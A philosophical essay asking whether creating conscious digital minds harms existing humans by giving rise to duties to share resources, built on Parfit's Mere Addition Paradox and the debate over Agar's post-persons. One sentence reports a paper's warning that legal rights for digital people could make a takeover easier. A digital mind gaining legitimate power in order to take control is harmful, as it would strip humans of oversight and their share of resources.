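# Does creating digital minds harm existing humans if it creates duties to share resources with them?

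## What is the two-step argument from creating digital minds to redistribution?

A digital mind is a conscious being that runs on computer hardware and whose interests matter morally. Philosophers have begun to ask what would follow if people learned to make such beings in large numbers. One possibility is a conflict over resources. The minds would need hardware and electricity, and because their interests matter, they could have a moral claim to a share of what humans now own. Software is easy to copy, so there might soon be far more of them than of humans. Suppose that making the minds takes nothing from anyone, but that justice then requires existing humans (the people alive when someone decides to make the minds) to hand over much of what they have. Did making the minds harm those humans?

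Definitions of "digital mind" vary. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of expert forecasts, reserves the term for systems with a capacity for subjective experience, while *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses a looser definition that does not require conscious experience. Philosophers disagree about whether a system with strong desires but no experiences could have strong claims to anything. The stricter definition avoids this disagreement, since nobody doubts that a conscious being with a good life can have interests.

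The worry about resources goes back to Robert Nozick's "utility monster" (1974), a being who gains more from whatever others give up than those others lose. Nozick objected that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, answered that nobody can imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as a human one, so the case is no test of utilitarianism. He added that people can imagine another kind of utility monster, an enormous population whose lives are each barely worth living but together contain a greater sum of happiness. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think that digital minds could have very strong claims to resources, either because there are so many of them or because each one gains so much. They find "utility monster" pejorative, so they use "super-beneficiary" for a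 being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources.

A digital mind might get more out of a resource than a human does, partly because it might need less to live on. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, there would be a powerful case for favouring the minds when energy is scarce. The same energy would then support 120 months of life instead of one. Computer hardware also switches far faster than neurons fire, so with enough of it a digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a human and fit thousands of subjective years into one calendar year.

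*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* also lists fast copying among the paths to super-beneficiaries, which seems to be a mistake. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a huge population of digital minds could enjoy most of the world's welfare without any one of them being better than a human at turning resources into welfare. The distinction matters below because a large group can claim resources in more than one way.

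### Three outcomes and three beliefs

The argument from creation to redistribution borrows its structure from Parfit's puzzle about human population. He compares outcome A, in which everyone is very well off, with outcome B, in which twice as many people live and all of them are worse off than anyone in A. He then introduces an intermediate outcome, A+, which adds to A an extra group whose lives are well worth living but less good than the original group's. To rule out social injustice, he supposes that the two groups live on opposite sides of an Atlantic that nobody has yet crossed.

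The same three outcomes can apply to humans and digital minds. In the figures below, zero is the level at which a life stops being worth living, so a mind at 20 has a modest but good life.

| Outcome | Humans | Digital minds | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at 100 each | none | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 at 100 each | 90 at 20 each | 2,800 | 28 |
| B | 10 at 40 each | 90 at 40 each | 4,000 | 40 |

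Most people, Parfit thinks, hold three beliefs about outcomes of this kind.

The first step is that A+ is not worse than A. The extra group in A+ have lives worth living and their existence is bad for nobody, so it is hard to say that it would have been better if they had never lived. Parfit answers people who say they have no view on such a strange comparison by imagining a different extra group, innocent people whose torturers keep them alive against their will. Everyone agrees that adding these people would make the outcome worse, which shows that we can compare outcomes with and without an extra group.

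The second belief is that B is better than A+. The same individuals exist in both, so familiar principles apply. Moving from A+ to B takes 60 from each of the 10 humans, a loss of 600, and gives 20 to each of the 90 minds, a gain of 1,800, so total welfare rises by 1,200. Equality also improves, since the gains all go to those who had less. Parfit says that to reject this belief, one would have to hold that the condition of the best-off matters most, and few people want to say that.

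The third is that B is worse than A. Compared directly, a world in which everyone has 100 looks better than a larger one in which everyone has 40.

These beliefs cannot all be true. If A+ is worse than B, and B is worse than A, then A+ must be worse than A, which contradicts the first belief. Parfit calls this the Mere Addition Paradox.

The second belief is a little easier to challenge in the digital case than in Parfit's own. His two groups are equal in size, so each person who gains in the move to B gains more than each person who loses. In the example here, each human loses three times what each mind gains, and total welfare rises only because there are so many minds. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) has a more lopsided version, in which a million people drop from 101 to 3 so that 99 million can rise from 1 to 3. *Repugnance and replacement*, a forum post that applies Huemer's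 case to artificial minds, notes that non-aggregative views may reject this step, because on such views many small gains to different individuals do not simply add up to outweigh a large loss to one. The caveat is fair, but B has higher total and average welfare than A+, is more equal, and lifts the worst-off from 20 to 40, so someone who refuses to add up gains and cares about the worst-off instead may well still prefer B.

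### The argument and the point in dispute

Someone who keeps the first two beliefs and gives up the third has the materials for the two-step argument:

1. Creating the digital minds takes the world from A to A+. A+ is not worse than A, because no human loses anything and every mind has a good life.
2. Redistributing resources takes the world from A+ to B, and B is better than A+.
3. An outcome that is better than something not worse than A is itself not worse than A. So B is not worse than A.
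4. If neither step makes things worse, it is acceptable to take both, even for people who foresee where the steps lead.
5. So it is acceptable to move from A to B by creating the minds and then redistributing.

Premise 4 is not part of Parfit's paradox. He applies "worse" to outcomes, not to acts or agents, so an argument about what people may do needs a premise connecting the two. Premise 2 also has a larger role here than in his paradox. If the minds have a just claim to equal treatment, then humans *owe* them redistribution and may not stop at A+. This is a triggered duty, a duty to transfer resources to digital minds that exists only because somebody created those minds.

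The dispute is over premise 1. Creation looks harmless only if one ignores redistribution. Just after the minds are created, each of the 10 humans still has 100. Once the humans have done what justice requires, each has 40, which is 60 less than if nobody had created the minds. Shulman and Bostrom mention a similar argument, which they trace to Nicholas Agar, against creating super-beneficiaries.

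Parfit anticipates the objection that the argument involves "a kind of trick", because the extra group's existence was supposed to be bad for no one, yet the original group is worse off by the time we reach B. He replies by supposing that A+ was the actual state of the world in some past century, with both groups already there, and that it never turned into B. Most people will still say that it would not have been better if the worse-off group had never existed, and that a change to B would have been an improvement. Since neither group came first in this version, nobody can say that the arrival of one was bad for the other. Huemer similarly explains in a footnote that "adding" people to a world need not mean a process in time, and can just mean thinking of another world with more people in it.

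The reply seems to succeed in defending premise 3's conclusion that B is not worse than A, but it does so by removing the group whose complaint is at issue. With digital minds, there is an original group whose members are alive at the moment of decision. Some of them make the decision, and they can foresee what they will have to give up. We can't tell from comparing three finished worlds whether those people have been wronged, or whether they may refuse. *Repugnance and replacement* accepts that B is better than A+ but still leans towards staying in A, on the ground that anyone in A who anticipates the switch to B should reject A+ from the start.

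In Huemer's own version, the first step also benefits the original million people, whose welfare rises from 100 to 101 when the extra people appear. A+ is therefore better for them too, and he concludes that the final outcome is better than A, not merely no worse. Anyone who expects digital minds to enrich humans before they claim anything is assuming something similar. The difficulty remains, because the original people gain 1 in the first step and lose 98 in the second.

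### Worse for whom?

How much the humans' complaint counts depends partly on what one thinks makes an outcome bad. On a person-affecting view, an act can be worse only if it is worse for someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* cites Parfit's wording of this intuition, "what is bad must be bad for someone", and Jan Narveson's remark that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

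Person-affecting views come in narrow and wide versions, which disagree about whether coming into existence can benefit the one who comes to exist. On a narrow view it cannot, because if the minds had never existed, that would not have been worse for anyone. Their good lives therefore give no reason to create them. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, states narrow principles for outcomes (an outcome cannot be worse if it would be worse for no one) and for acts (an act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one). He thinks both are deeply mistaken. On the wide view he prefers, a person who comes to have a life worth living receives an "existential benefit", and an outcome can be worse by being less good for people, including people who would exist in only one of the two outcomes.

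Suppose we simply add up gains and losses. Going from A to B, a narrow view counts a human loss of 600 and no gain. A wide view also counts the 90 new lives at 40 each as a benefit of 3,600, which makes B much better than A. Going from A+ to B, the result is the same on both views, because the minds exist either way and their gain of 1,800 counts on both. Adding up gains and losses on a narrow view therefore leads to all three of Parfit's inconsistent beliefs: A+ is not worse than A, B is better than A+, and B is worse than A.

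### Claims from equality and claims from efficiency

The argument works only if the new minds have full claims, meaning that their interests weigh as much as equally strong human interests and that they have the same standing as humans when people divide resources. This is a working assumption, with some support from a principle that Shulman and Bostrom discuss. Under that principle, two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status whatever they are made of, and a companion principle extends this to differences in how they came to exist. But many digital minds would differ from humans in both functionality and experience, and these principles do not settle what such minds could claim.

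The example makes the minds worse off than the humans so that equality and efficiency both support the transfer in A+. The minds have less, and they gain more from the transfer than the humans lose. If the minds instead started at 200 each and the humans at 100, the same transfer, 60 from each human and 20 to each mind, would still raise the total by 1,200. But it would leave humans at 40 and minds at 220, widening the gap between them from 100 to 180. Someone who cares about equality of welfare should then want resources to go from the minds to the humans. When the minds are already better off, a claim against humans has to rest either on the minds' greater gain per unit of resource or on a rule that everyone gets the same amount of resources, however well their life is going.

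Shulman and Bostrom argue that if humans and fast-multiplying digital minds received an equal basic income, it would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. They think that giving equal weight to equal benefits would be no better for humans, because the money would go to minds with low living costs, where it could buy a year of life for a digital mind instead of a day for a human. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that non-discrimination doesn't require equal stipends. Many countries pay disability benefits only to disabled people, and few people call that unfair. If humans need more than digital minds to reach the same standard of living, a state could likewise pay them more without treating anybody as inferior. This reply seems right about equality, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks resources should go wherever they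 do the most good.

An example in *Repugnance and replacement* shows how much the two kinds of claim can differ in what they justify. In its version of A+, humans have a welfare of 2,000 each, and 10 trillion artificial minds serve them at a welfare of 1. In its version of B, the minds have 10,000 each, and the 8 billion humans now alive die early, with 10 each. Equality could justify moving resources to the minds until the two groups were level, but only efficiency could justify moving more.

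## Is creating minds with claims on our resources a mere addition?

The belief that A+ is not worse than A depends on how the extra group affects everyone else. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) uses the term "mere addition" for cases where one of two outcomes contains extra people whose lives are worth living, who affect no one else, and whose existence involves no social injustice. If digital minds meet all three conditions, it is hard to say what could be wrong with creating them. If they fail any of them, the first step of the two-step argument needs another defence.

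The minds have good lives by assumption, so they seem to meet that condition. But the philosopher Gregory Kavka thought it undesirable that anyone should live a "restricted" life, one that may be worth living overall but lacks something that generally makes human lives valuable. A digital mind without a body, a childhood or a family might well count as restricted. Parfit replies that some infertile people and some blind people have lives well worth living, and that it is not bad that they exist. He finds Kavka's view plausible only for lives gravely lacking in everything that can make a life worth living, and a mind with a modest but good life is better off than that.

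In a mere addition, the extra people must not affect anyone else, for better or worse. *Futures with Digital Minds* suggests that there may be economic demand for digital minds because they are useful, perhaps for several per human. Minds made for their usefulness would change human lives once they started work, even if nobody ever transferred anything to them.

The remaining issue is social injustice, which Parfit says the inequality in A+ might involve if it were "both known, and removable". With digital minds it would usually be both, because their makers could find out how well off the minds were and could improve their position with more hardware or electricity.

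### An ocean and an incurable disability

Because nobody has crossed the Atlantic, the people of Europe, Asia and Africa have never heard of the people in the Americas. This satisfies two conditions, that neither group can affect the other and that nobody can blame the better-off for failing to share.

Parfit is just as careful about how A+ turns into B. It first becomes Divided B, in which both groups have reached the same level but still cannot communicate. Natural changes in the environment bring this about, perhaps over two centuries, and people cross the ocean only afterwards. So nobody in the story has to decide to give something up for somebody else.

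Parfit's 1986 essay has a second version without the ocean. Both groups now live in one society, and one is worse off because of a "handicap which cannot be cured", such as deafness. The inequality is no longer hidden, but nobody can remove it, so the hearing people are not withholding a remedy. However, a society that cannot cure deafness can still pay for interpreters or give deaf people more money, and many would say that justice requires it to. For the example to be free of injustice, we also have to suppose that no transfer of any kind would make the deaf people better off.

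He then imagines that a cure appears, which would burden the hearing people less than it would benefit the deaf people, and compares this to the move from A+ to B. It is hard to deny that curing the deaf people would be an improvement. But the cure also changes the first comparison. The deaf people were only unlucky before it existed, but a society that now declines to provide it may be treating them unjustly, and their existence no longer counts as a mere addition. Parfit can take the two stages separately because he is comparing outcomes, but somebody deciding whether to create digital minds has to consider both together, knowing that the minds would be worse off than humans and that humans could give up resources to change this.

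### What happens if humans share, and if they don't

In the running example, creating the digital minds is not a mere addition, whatever the humans do. The 10 humans have 100 each, the 90 digital minds have 20 each, and justice requires the humans to bring everyone to 40. If the humans do so, each loses 60, so the minds' existence affects them. If they refuse, each keeps 100, but the minds' existence involves injustice. If they compromise, with each human giving up 30 and each mind gaining 10, the humans still lose and some injustice remains.

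Under current law, humans seem more likely to refuse to share resources with digital minds than to share them. Digital people will by default have no legally protected rights, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The paper suggests there is a case for letting them hold property, make contracts and bring tort claims against humans. It also warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. If so, meeting their claims might affect humans well beyond the loss of the resources shared.

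Some philosophers would still call the refusal case a mere addition. In *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, Qizilbash lists Parfit's three conditions, then drops the one about injustice for simplicity, as some earlier discussions do. His example starts with two people at 10, adds two more at 1, and then puts all four at 8. Dropping the condition matters little when the only task is to rank those outcomes. It matters more here, because a world in which humans keep everything and ignore the minds' just claims would then count as a mere addition.

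The dilemma is a good one, but it works only where a transfer is possible and justice demands it, so it doesn't show that creating digital minds is *never* a mere addition.

Suppose that humans launch a probe carrying digital minds to another star, that building it uses no resources anyone will miss, and that neither signals nor supplies can reach it after the launch. The minds live at 20, and nobody on Earth can change that. Like the Atlantic case, this seems to meet all the conditions. One might still ask whether the humans should have put better hardware on board, since being unable to send resources later does not excuse an unfair allocation before the launch.

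A developer could get a similar result on Earth by designing minds whose welfare cannot rise above 20 however much hardware they have. This is more troubling than the deafness case because the developer chose the limit, whereas the deafness was bad luck. If the developer could have made the same minds without the limit, the minds seem to have a complaint about the design, even though giving them more resources now would not help them.

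The other way out is to say that sharing would be generous but not a duty. Parfit considers something like this in a version of his paradox where the people live at different times. The Sun is going to scorch the Earth's surface, and people dig caves where humanity survives for many thousands of years, ten billion people at a time. Life in the caves is worth living but far less good than life on the surface was. If the people on the surface know early enough, they can make sacrifices that would benefit the first cave-dwellers much more than they would harm the people making them. Parfit says some would call this a duty and others merely admirable. He doesn't need to decide, because the sacrifices make the outcome better on either view.

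Whether humans do wrong by keeping their 100 matters a great deal for the dilemma. If they don't, the minds can go on living at 20 without injustice and without affecting anyone else. Humans may often be able to refuse claims from efficiency without doing wrong. If a digital mind would get more out of some electricity than a human does, that is a reason to think the world would be better if the mind had it, but it isn't obviously unjust for the human to keep it. A claim from equality is harder to treat as a request for generosity, at least when the minds are worse off through no fault of their own and the humans could easily help.

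Nearly every human birth also fails the definition of a mere addition, because a baby needs food, care and schooling from people who already exist. If they provide these things, the baby has affected them, and if they do not, they have wronged it. Yet few people conclude that births make the world worse. The dilemma does not show that A+ is worse than A, but it does mean we cannot settle the question just by saying that the minds' existence is bad for nobody and involves no injustice.

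### How much does the inequality count?

In 1984 Parfit thought that whether inequality makes an outcome worse depends on how it comes about. It does if some existing people are worse off than others, but not if, as in A+, there are extra people whose lives are worth living but who are worse off than those who already exist. He accepted that the inequality in A+ is a bad feature and that it would be better if the extra people were as well off as everyone else, but he denied that it would be better if they had never existed.

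Parfit took back part of this in 1996, in a footnote to *Acts and Outcomes*, his reply to the philosopher David Boonin-Vail. He says that he should not have claimed that the badness of the inequality in A+ could depend on how it came about. He doesn't give a reason there, but one is easy to supply. Imagine two worlds, each with 10 humans at 100 and 90 digital minds at 20. In the first, the humans came first and made the digital minds. In the second, both groups appeared at the same moment. If everyone's life goes exactly as well in both worlds, it would be odd to think that the gap between the groups is bad in the second but harmless in the first.

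The retraction does not commit Parfit to saying that A+ is worse than A. He had already given a simpler defence of A+ in 1986, and it still stands. He said that the inequality, even if it seems bad, does not seem to justify the view that the extra people should never have existed. But nobody can now say that the gap between humans and digital minds doesn't matter because it arose through creation. The inequality is equally bad whether the minds are on an unreachable probe or in a nearby data centre, although putting them out of reach removes the injustice. An egalitarian who thinks the gap bad enough to make A+ worse would therefore also have to say that it would have been better if the minds on the probe had never lived, because of their inequality with people they will never meet.

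### What the past-tense version saves

The objection that the argument involves "a kind of trick" concerns the original group's losses rather than inequality. In *Reasons and Persons* the objector goes further than in the 1986 essay and concludes that these losses make A+ worse than A. Parfit replies much as he does in the essay, by treating A+ as the actual past. He places it in the ninth century, so that we already know what followed and need not worry about what A+ might lead to.

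Parfit then answers a more careful objection, that A+ is worse than A only when a change from A+ to B is *possible*. If this were right, whether it was bad that a group of people ever lived could depend on whether an event that never happened was possible. Parfit doesn't think the goodness of outcomes can depend on that. But he allows that the claim might be plausible "if we were discussing what people ought to do", since whether I ought to act in one way can depend on what else I could do. Nobody in the ninth-century case is choosing between A, A+ and B.

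With digital minds, somebody is choosing, and what follows is exactly what the existing humans are worried about. The past-tense version saves the ranking of B as no worse than A, but it doesn't settle whether the people living in A may bring A+ about. (That gap between outcomes and choices is what Parfit and Boonin-Vail went on to argue about.)

Parfit considers an objection very close to the worry about triggered duties. In discussing a later version of the paradox, he imagines someone claiming that once the separated groups can communicate more easily, their inequality will become an injustice that somebody ought to correct, and that correcting it will leave a worse outcome than the one without the extra groups. He replies that we can assume, as part of the case, that the redistribution will never happen. That assumption is fair in a thought experiment about the value of outcomes, but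 people who are about to create digital minds can't make it unless they already plan to deny the minds what justice requires.

In an endnote in the same book, Parfit raises the possibility, which he credits to Frances Myrna Kamm and J. L. Mackie, that we might have an egalitarian duty to turn A+ into B even though this would not make the outcome better. He thinks this could be at most a partial solution to his paradox. It would be bad for existing humans. The two-step argument would fail, because B would not be better than A+, but once the minds existed the humans would still have to give up 60 each.

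Rendall (2012), in *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*, argues that adding people can make a world worse if the redistribution it calls for leads to a world worse than the original. In his example, a world called J contains one person, Robinson, whose life is well worth living. J+ adds a million sweatshop workers whose lives are barely worth living. In K, Robinson goes to work too, and all 1,000,001 people get heating, padded chairs and a radio. Rendall thinks J is better than K, because anyone would prefer one good life to any number of sweatshop lives. But once the workers exist, their preferences together outweigh Robinson's, so K is better than J+. He concludes that J+ is worse than J, because the inequality in J+ makes it better to move to K, which is worse than J.

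This is nearly the complaint that existing humans might make about digital minds, but as a claim about outcomes it has two problems. Parfit had warned that we cannot call A+ worse than A simply because it is worse than B, which is worse than A. That would mean rejecting one of three inconsistent beliefs only because it conflicts with the other two. Rendall does name a feature of J+ that is supposed to make it worse, but the feature matters only because of what it leads to. If the workers were on the unreachable probe, the inequality could never lead to anything, and it is hard to see why it would still make the outcome worse.

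Rendall later gave up this claim. In the revised version of *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, he holds that J+ is at least as good as J, since the addition makes nobody worse off. He still thinks that K is better than J+ and that J is better than K, so he accepts a circular ranking. That is a serious drawback, and a circular ranking gives Robinson little help in deciding whether he should want the workers to exist. The original argument may work better as advice, because someone in J who knows that J+ would oblige him to go on to K has a reason to stay there, whether or not J+ is a worse world.

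### When the addition first makes humans better off

So far the minds' arrival has left existing humans no better or worse off. Parfit's 1986 essay also presents the Second Paradox, in which the larger population includes everyone from the smaller one and all of them are *better* off. Parfit imagines a far future, Alpha, in which humans have colonised thousands of planets. The best-off people are at level 105, and a great many other groups are at 45. In the alternative, a much smaller population lives on just two planets. All of these people would have been at 105 in Alpha, but here they are below that level. Travel across the galaxy is too difficult for the best-off in Alpha to help the others, so again there is no injustice.

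Alpha seems better than the smaller outcome, not just no worse. Had the smaller outcome come about instead, everyone in it would have been worse off than in Alpha, and the other people in Alpha would have missed out on lives worth living. Redistribution then leads to Beta, where the people at 105 lose a little and an equally large group at 45 gains much more. Repeating these moves through a long series of outcomes leads to a vast population whose lives are all barely worth living. On this argument, since each step is an improvement, the last outcome must be the best.

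This argument is harder to resist than the original paradox. If each step is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first, but a series of steps that are each "not worse" can end in something worse. *How many people should there be?*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates this with a music competition. A cellist may be no worse than a pianist, and a second pianist no worse than the cellist, although the second pianist is clearly worse than the first. So someone who says only that each step is no worse can accept every step and still reject the conclusion.

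Parfit pointed out in 1996 that the Second Paradox also "does not involve mere addition". The extra people can affect everyone else, which makes the paradox a closer model for digital minds that people create because they are useful.

Suppose that the 90 minds arrive at 20 and their work raises each human from 100 to 105. If justice still requires everyone to end up at 40, each human gives up 65 instead of 60 and still ends up at 40. The "trick" objection therefore still applies to the sequence as a whole, but it need not apply after every step. Parfit's redistributions are small, and humans who rose to 105 and then gave away 4 would still be better off than they were at 100. Whether humans end up worse off depends on whether the claims on them grow larger than their gains.

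Parfit reports that Robert Adams and Larry Temkin criticised this argument for relying on the kind of person-affecting consideration that he elsewhere tells us to ignore. To show that the larger outcome is better, he appeals to the fact that the same individuals would be worse off in the smaller one. He agrees that the argument can't essentially depend on this fact, but says he may fairly point out that it makes the conclusion hard to deny. Anyone who uses the argument to recommend digital minds to existing humans must count the humans' later loss of 65 if they count the humans' gain of 5 as a reason to create the minds. If it makes no difference which individuals gain or lose, the humans' gain of 5 has no special weight either.

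Parfit's own reply to the Second Paradox is perfectionism, the view that a change that destroys one of the best things in life can be for the worse, even if it brings a great net benefit to the people affected. His example is a redistribution in which the world loses Mozart's music. He admits that the view seems to him "at times, crazy". Perfectionism protects the music rather than the people who currently enjoy it, so if digital minds could appreciate Mozart as well as humans do, a perfectionist would have no particular reason to object to transferring resources to them.

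*How many people should there be?* suggests a different reply. Perhaps we should judge the larger outcome in advance, since we are choosing between future populations, and not in retrospect, from the position of people who exist in it and naturally don't regret it. The notes tentatively take this to favour the outcome with the highest average welfare. That principle is not promising because, as Parfit observes, it can make the case for having a child depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. But we can judge in advance without caring about averages. The 10 humans in A can see that their welfare would rise from 100 to 105 and then fall to 40, and they can object to the first step because they know about the second.

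## Is a loss that duty requires a harm done by creating the claimant?

In the running example, creating the digital minds seems to leave each human with 60 less. But the humans hand over the 60 themselves because they owe it, and nobody robs or cheats them. So it isn't obvious that whoever created the minds has harmed the humans.

Shulman and Bostrom describe an argument that assumes the loss counts against creation. Once super-beneficiaries exist, they would have a dominant claim to scarce resources, and humans would have to transfer a great deal to them, perhaps everything, so we have reason not to create them. Shulman and Bostrom call this "at least" a human-relative reason, one that non-humans need not share. They suggest that the argument's defenders could appeal to a person-affecting principle, on which we have duties only to people who exist. We would then have no duty to create super-beneficiaries,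 and we would have a duty not to create them if doing so would harm existing people.

This argument is strongest for someone who thinks that beings can make heavy demands on us once they exist, but have no claim to be brought into existence. Many people think something like this about children. A simple utilitarian can't use the argument, despite agreeing that humans would have to give everything up. Shulman and Bostrom say that on this view, if everyone complied, we ought to let humanity perish once humans were no longer useful to the super-beneficiaries. But a simple utilitarian would also think it good that the super-beneficiaries existed, so the human loss would be no reason to prevent their creation. People who think giving away one's own possessions is generous rather than obligatory have less to fear from creating them.

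### Agar's post-persons

Shulman and Bostrom credit the argument to *Humanity's End* (2010), a book by the philosopher Nicholas Agar. His later article *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (2012) sets out a version about "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than ordinary people. A being's moral status is how much it counts in its own right compared with other beings. Most people think a person has a higher status than a sheep, and Agar thinks a post-person would have a higher status than a person. He mainly means humans who have greatly enhanced their own minds, but the argument would apply just as well to software.

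Agar assumes that post-persons would treat ordinary people exactly as morality requires, and he thinks that this could still be very bad for ordinary people. At present it may be permissible to sacrifice a few people in a "supreme emergency", for example to stop a nuclear reactor from destroying a town. But it is not permissible to sacrifice people for what Agar calls a "supreme opportunity", such as a deadly medical experiment whose results would greatly benefit others. Humans sacrifice monkeys in such experiments, and Agar thinks that this is permissible because monkeys have a lower moral status than the people who benefit. If he is right, people are protected now because nobody has a higher moral status than they do, and they would lose this protection when post-persons arrived.

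Agar considers the alternative that people's own capacity for practical reasoning protects them. Creating post-persons wouldn't take that capacity away. He prefers the first explanation because the other differences in status that we know of seem to permit sacrifice. For example, we may feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys. This evidence is weak, since it consists of two comparisons and anyone who objects to experiments on monkeys will reject one of them.

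Agar's discussion of complaints is the most useful part of the article for digital minds. He argues that ordinary people could not complain when post-persons sacrificed them, because the sacrifice would be justified, but they could complain about the earlier choice to create post-persons. He compares this with climate change. If warming destroys much of the world's farmland and governments then divide the remaining food fairly, people who go hungry have no complaint about the division, but they do have one about the choices that made food scarce. Agar calls post-persons "morally needy" and thinks that, since we have no obligation to create them, we should avoid their needs by not creating them.

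### Could the harm be compensated or outweighed?

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, calls the harm that worries Agar a "meta-harm", which is becoming more liable to be permissibly harmed. Someone could suffer it without being sacrificed, just by losing protection they used to have. Douglas accepts that creating post-persons might make ordinary people worse off in this respect. He is not convinced that it would make them worse off overall, or that it would be wrong even if it did.

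In Agar's sense, benefits compensate for a harm when they leave the person harmed no worse off overall. Agar expects post-persons to offer little compensation, and he again argues from how humans treat animals. Monkeys suffer in research on Parkinson's disease, but people would object if a doctor put a monkey ahead of a human on the waiting list for a treatment that the research produced.

Douglas replies that Agar uses the wrong evidence, because humans often mistreat animals, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anybody. Agar should instead ask whether animals would be worse off in a world where humans treated them only in justified ways than in a world without humans. The answer depends on how much compensation morality would require humans to give the animals they harmed, which Douglas says Agar does not discuss. The waiting-list case is slightly relevant, but it shows only that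 people would treat the human first, and humans might still owe the monkeys a good deal of compensation.

The same mistake is easy to make about digital minds. If we assume that the minds will take only their just share, the history of strong groups exploiting weak ones is poor evidence of what humans would lose. The size of the loss would depend instead on how much wealth the minds add and what share of the total humans could justly keep.

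Even if the harm went uncompensated, Douglas thinks other considerations might outweigh it. Post-persons might have extremely rich lives, which could be a reason to create them. He imagines a God-like observer of a world with all the animals in ours but no people. The observer can create people, many of whom will have rich and fulfilling lives, but this will make the animals' lives worse, partly because they will be more liable to be sacrificed. Douglas doesn't think it's clear that creating the people would be wrong. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, adds that ordinary people could lose some immunity to permissible harm without the overall distribution of this immunity becoming worse.

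Persson (2013), in *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?*, makes a similar point in accusing Agar of bias. Even if creating post-persons leaves ordinary people worse off than before, it follows only that the creation is bad for ordinary people. To show that it is bad overall, Agar would also have to show that the benefits to post-persons don't outweigh the burdens, and Persson thinks Agar just assumes this.

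The charge of bias is fair if Agar is judging which outcome is better. In the running example, B is worse than A for every human but may still be better overall. But neither Persson's objection nor the God-like observer gives us reason to deny that the humans are harmed. The observer is not one of the animals and has nothing to lose. Existing humans deciding whether to create digital minds are more like animals who have been given the choice. They can accept everything Douglas says about the value of the new lives and still point out that they themselves will be worse off. The outweighing reply also assumes that the fact that a new life would be good is a reason to create it, which people with narrow person-affecting views will not accept.

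Douglas also replies that existing people who turned themselves into post-persons might benefit, since they would become less liable to be sacrificed. This reply works less well for digital minds. A human who became a digital mind by uploading might benefit similarly, but a mind built from scratch has no earlier life to improve.

Showing that the humans' later loss is justified does not answer Agar's objection. He already grants that post-persons' decisions would be justified, and objects to the earlier decision that made ordinary people subject to them. His objection would therefore stand even if Rakić (2014) were right about the extreme position he defends in *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*. Rakić argues that morally enhanced post-persons probably wouldn't annihilate ordinary people, but that if they decided to, their decision would necessarily be morally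 superior to ordinary people's wish to go on existing.

### Higher status and equal claims

People disagree about whether any being could have a higher moral status than a person. Hauskeller (2013), in *The moral status of post-persons*, finds too little reason to expect that enhanced humans would, and denies that creating them would be wrong even if they did. He thinks that talk of moral status is mostly shorthand for differences in capacities that strike us as morally relevant. Rocks, for example, have no status because they can't feel or think, so nothing we do can hurt them.

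Allen Buchanan doubts that there are moral statuses higher than that of persons, partly because nobody can describe one. Agar (2013), in *Still afraid of needy post-persons*, replies that we should expect to be unable to describe them. Mice that understood practical reasoning well enough to see why people outrank them would be capable of the reasoning that makes someone a person, and so would be persons themselves. Agar admits that our inability is equally compatible with post-persons, beings with a higher status than ours, being impossible. He relies instead on induction. Rocks, sheep and people all differ in status, so he finds it unlikely that the series stops at people.

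The case against creating digital minds doesn't depend on this dispute, because the minds in the running example have the same status as humans. That makes their arrival less dangerous than that of Agar's post-persons. On Agar's explanation, people may not be sacrificed for others' benefit so long as nobody involved outranks them, so humans would keep their protection against being killed in experiments. But they would lose part of their share of resources, even if everyone counts equally. If 10 people divide a fixed stock equally, each gets a tenth, and if 90 more people join them, each gets a hundredth.

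A smaller share can still be a very serious loss, and it could be fatal if it fell below what a human needs to live. But that human could claim the necessities of life on the same terms as any digital mind, whereas Agar's ordinary people could not claim them on equal terms with post-persons.

Super-beneficiaries complicate this contrast. Shulman and Bostrom reserve the term "super-patient" for a being with superhuman moral status, so a super-beneficiary could have the same status as a human and simply gain more from resources. Sparrow (2012), in *The perils of post-persons*, points out that if moral status is based on interests, it is easy to imagine beings that deserve more consideration than we do, such as beings that live for hundreds of centuries or feel pleasures we can't imagine. Sparrow thinks this makes the threat greater than Agar allows. He also doubts that post-persons would respect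 ordinary people's rights, given how humans treat animals, but that worry is about injustice, not about what justice would require. If beings with stronger interests are entitled to more, humans could lose heavily to super-beneficiaries, whether or not the difference is called one of status. However, these claims would be based on efficiency, which makes them easier to refuse than claims based on equality.

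### Worse off than what?

The simplest way to defend the humans' complaint is with the counterfactual account of harm, on which an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Creating the minds therefore harms each human by 60 if the humans then share, and not at all if they keep everything.

Redistribution also harms each human by 60, because they could have stayed in A+ with 100. Both acts were necessary for the same loss of 60, so each made the whole difference, and the two harms don't add up to a loss of 120. Similarly, if one person copies a house key, another switches off the alarm, and a burglar needs both to get in, each of the two made the whole difference to the burglary. The counterfactual account implies that both acts harmed the humans, but it doesn't determine which one they are entitled to complain about.

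The account faces a familiar difficulty when someone else would have done the same thing. Suppose one company creates the minds, but a rival would have created them the same afternoon if the first had held back. The humans would have ended up at 40 either way, so the company seems not to have harmed them. The rival didn't harm them either, because it did nothing. But it would be very strange if each human could lose 60 without anyone having harmed them. One could say the two companies harmed them together, since the humans would have kept their 100 if both had held back. Or one could say a company harms people when it actually causes their loss, even if a rival would otherwise have caused it.

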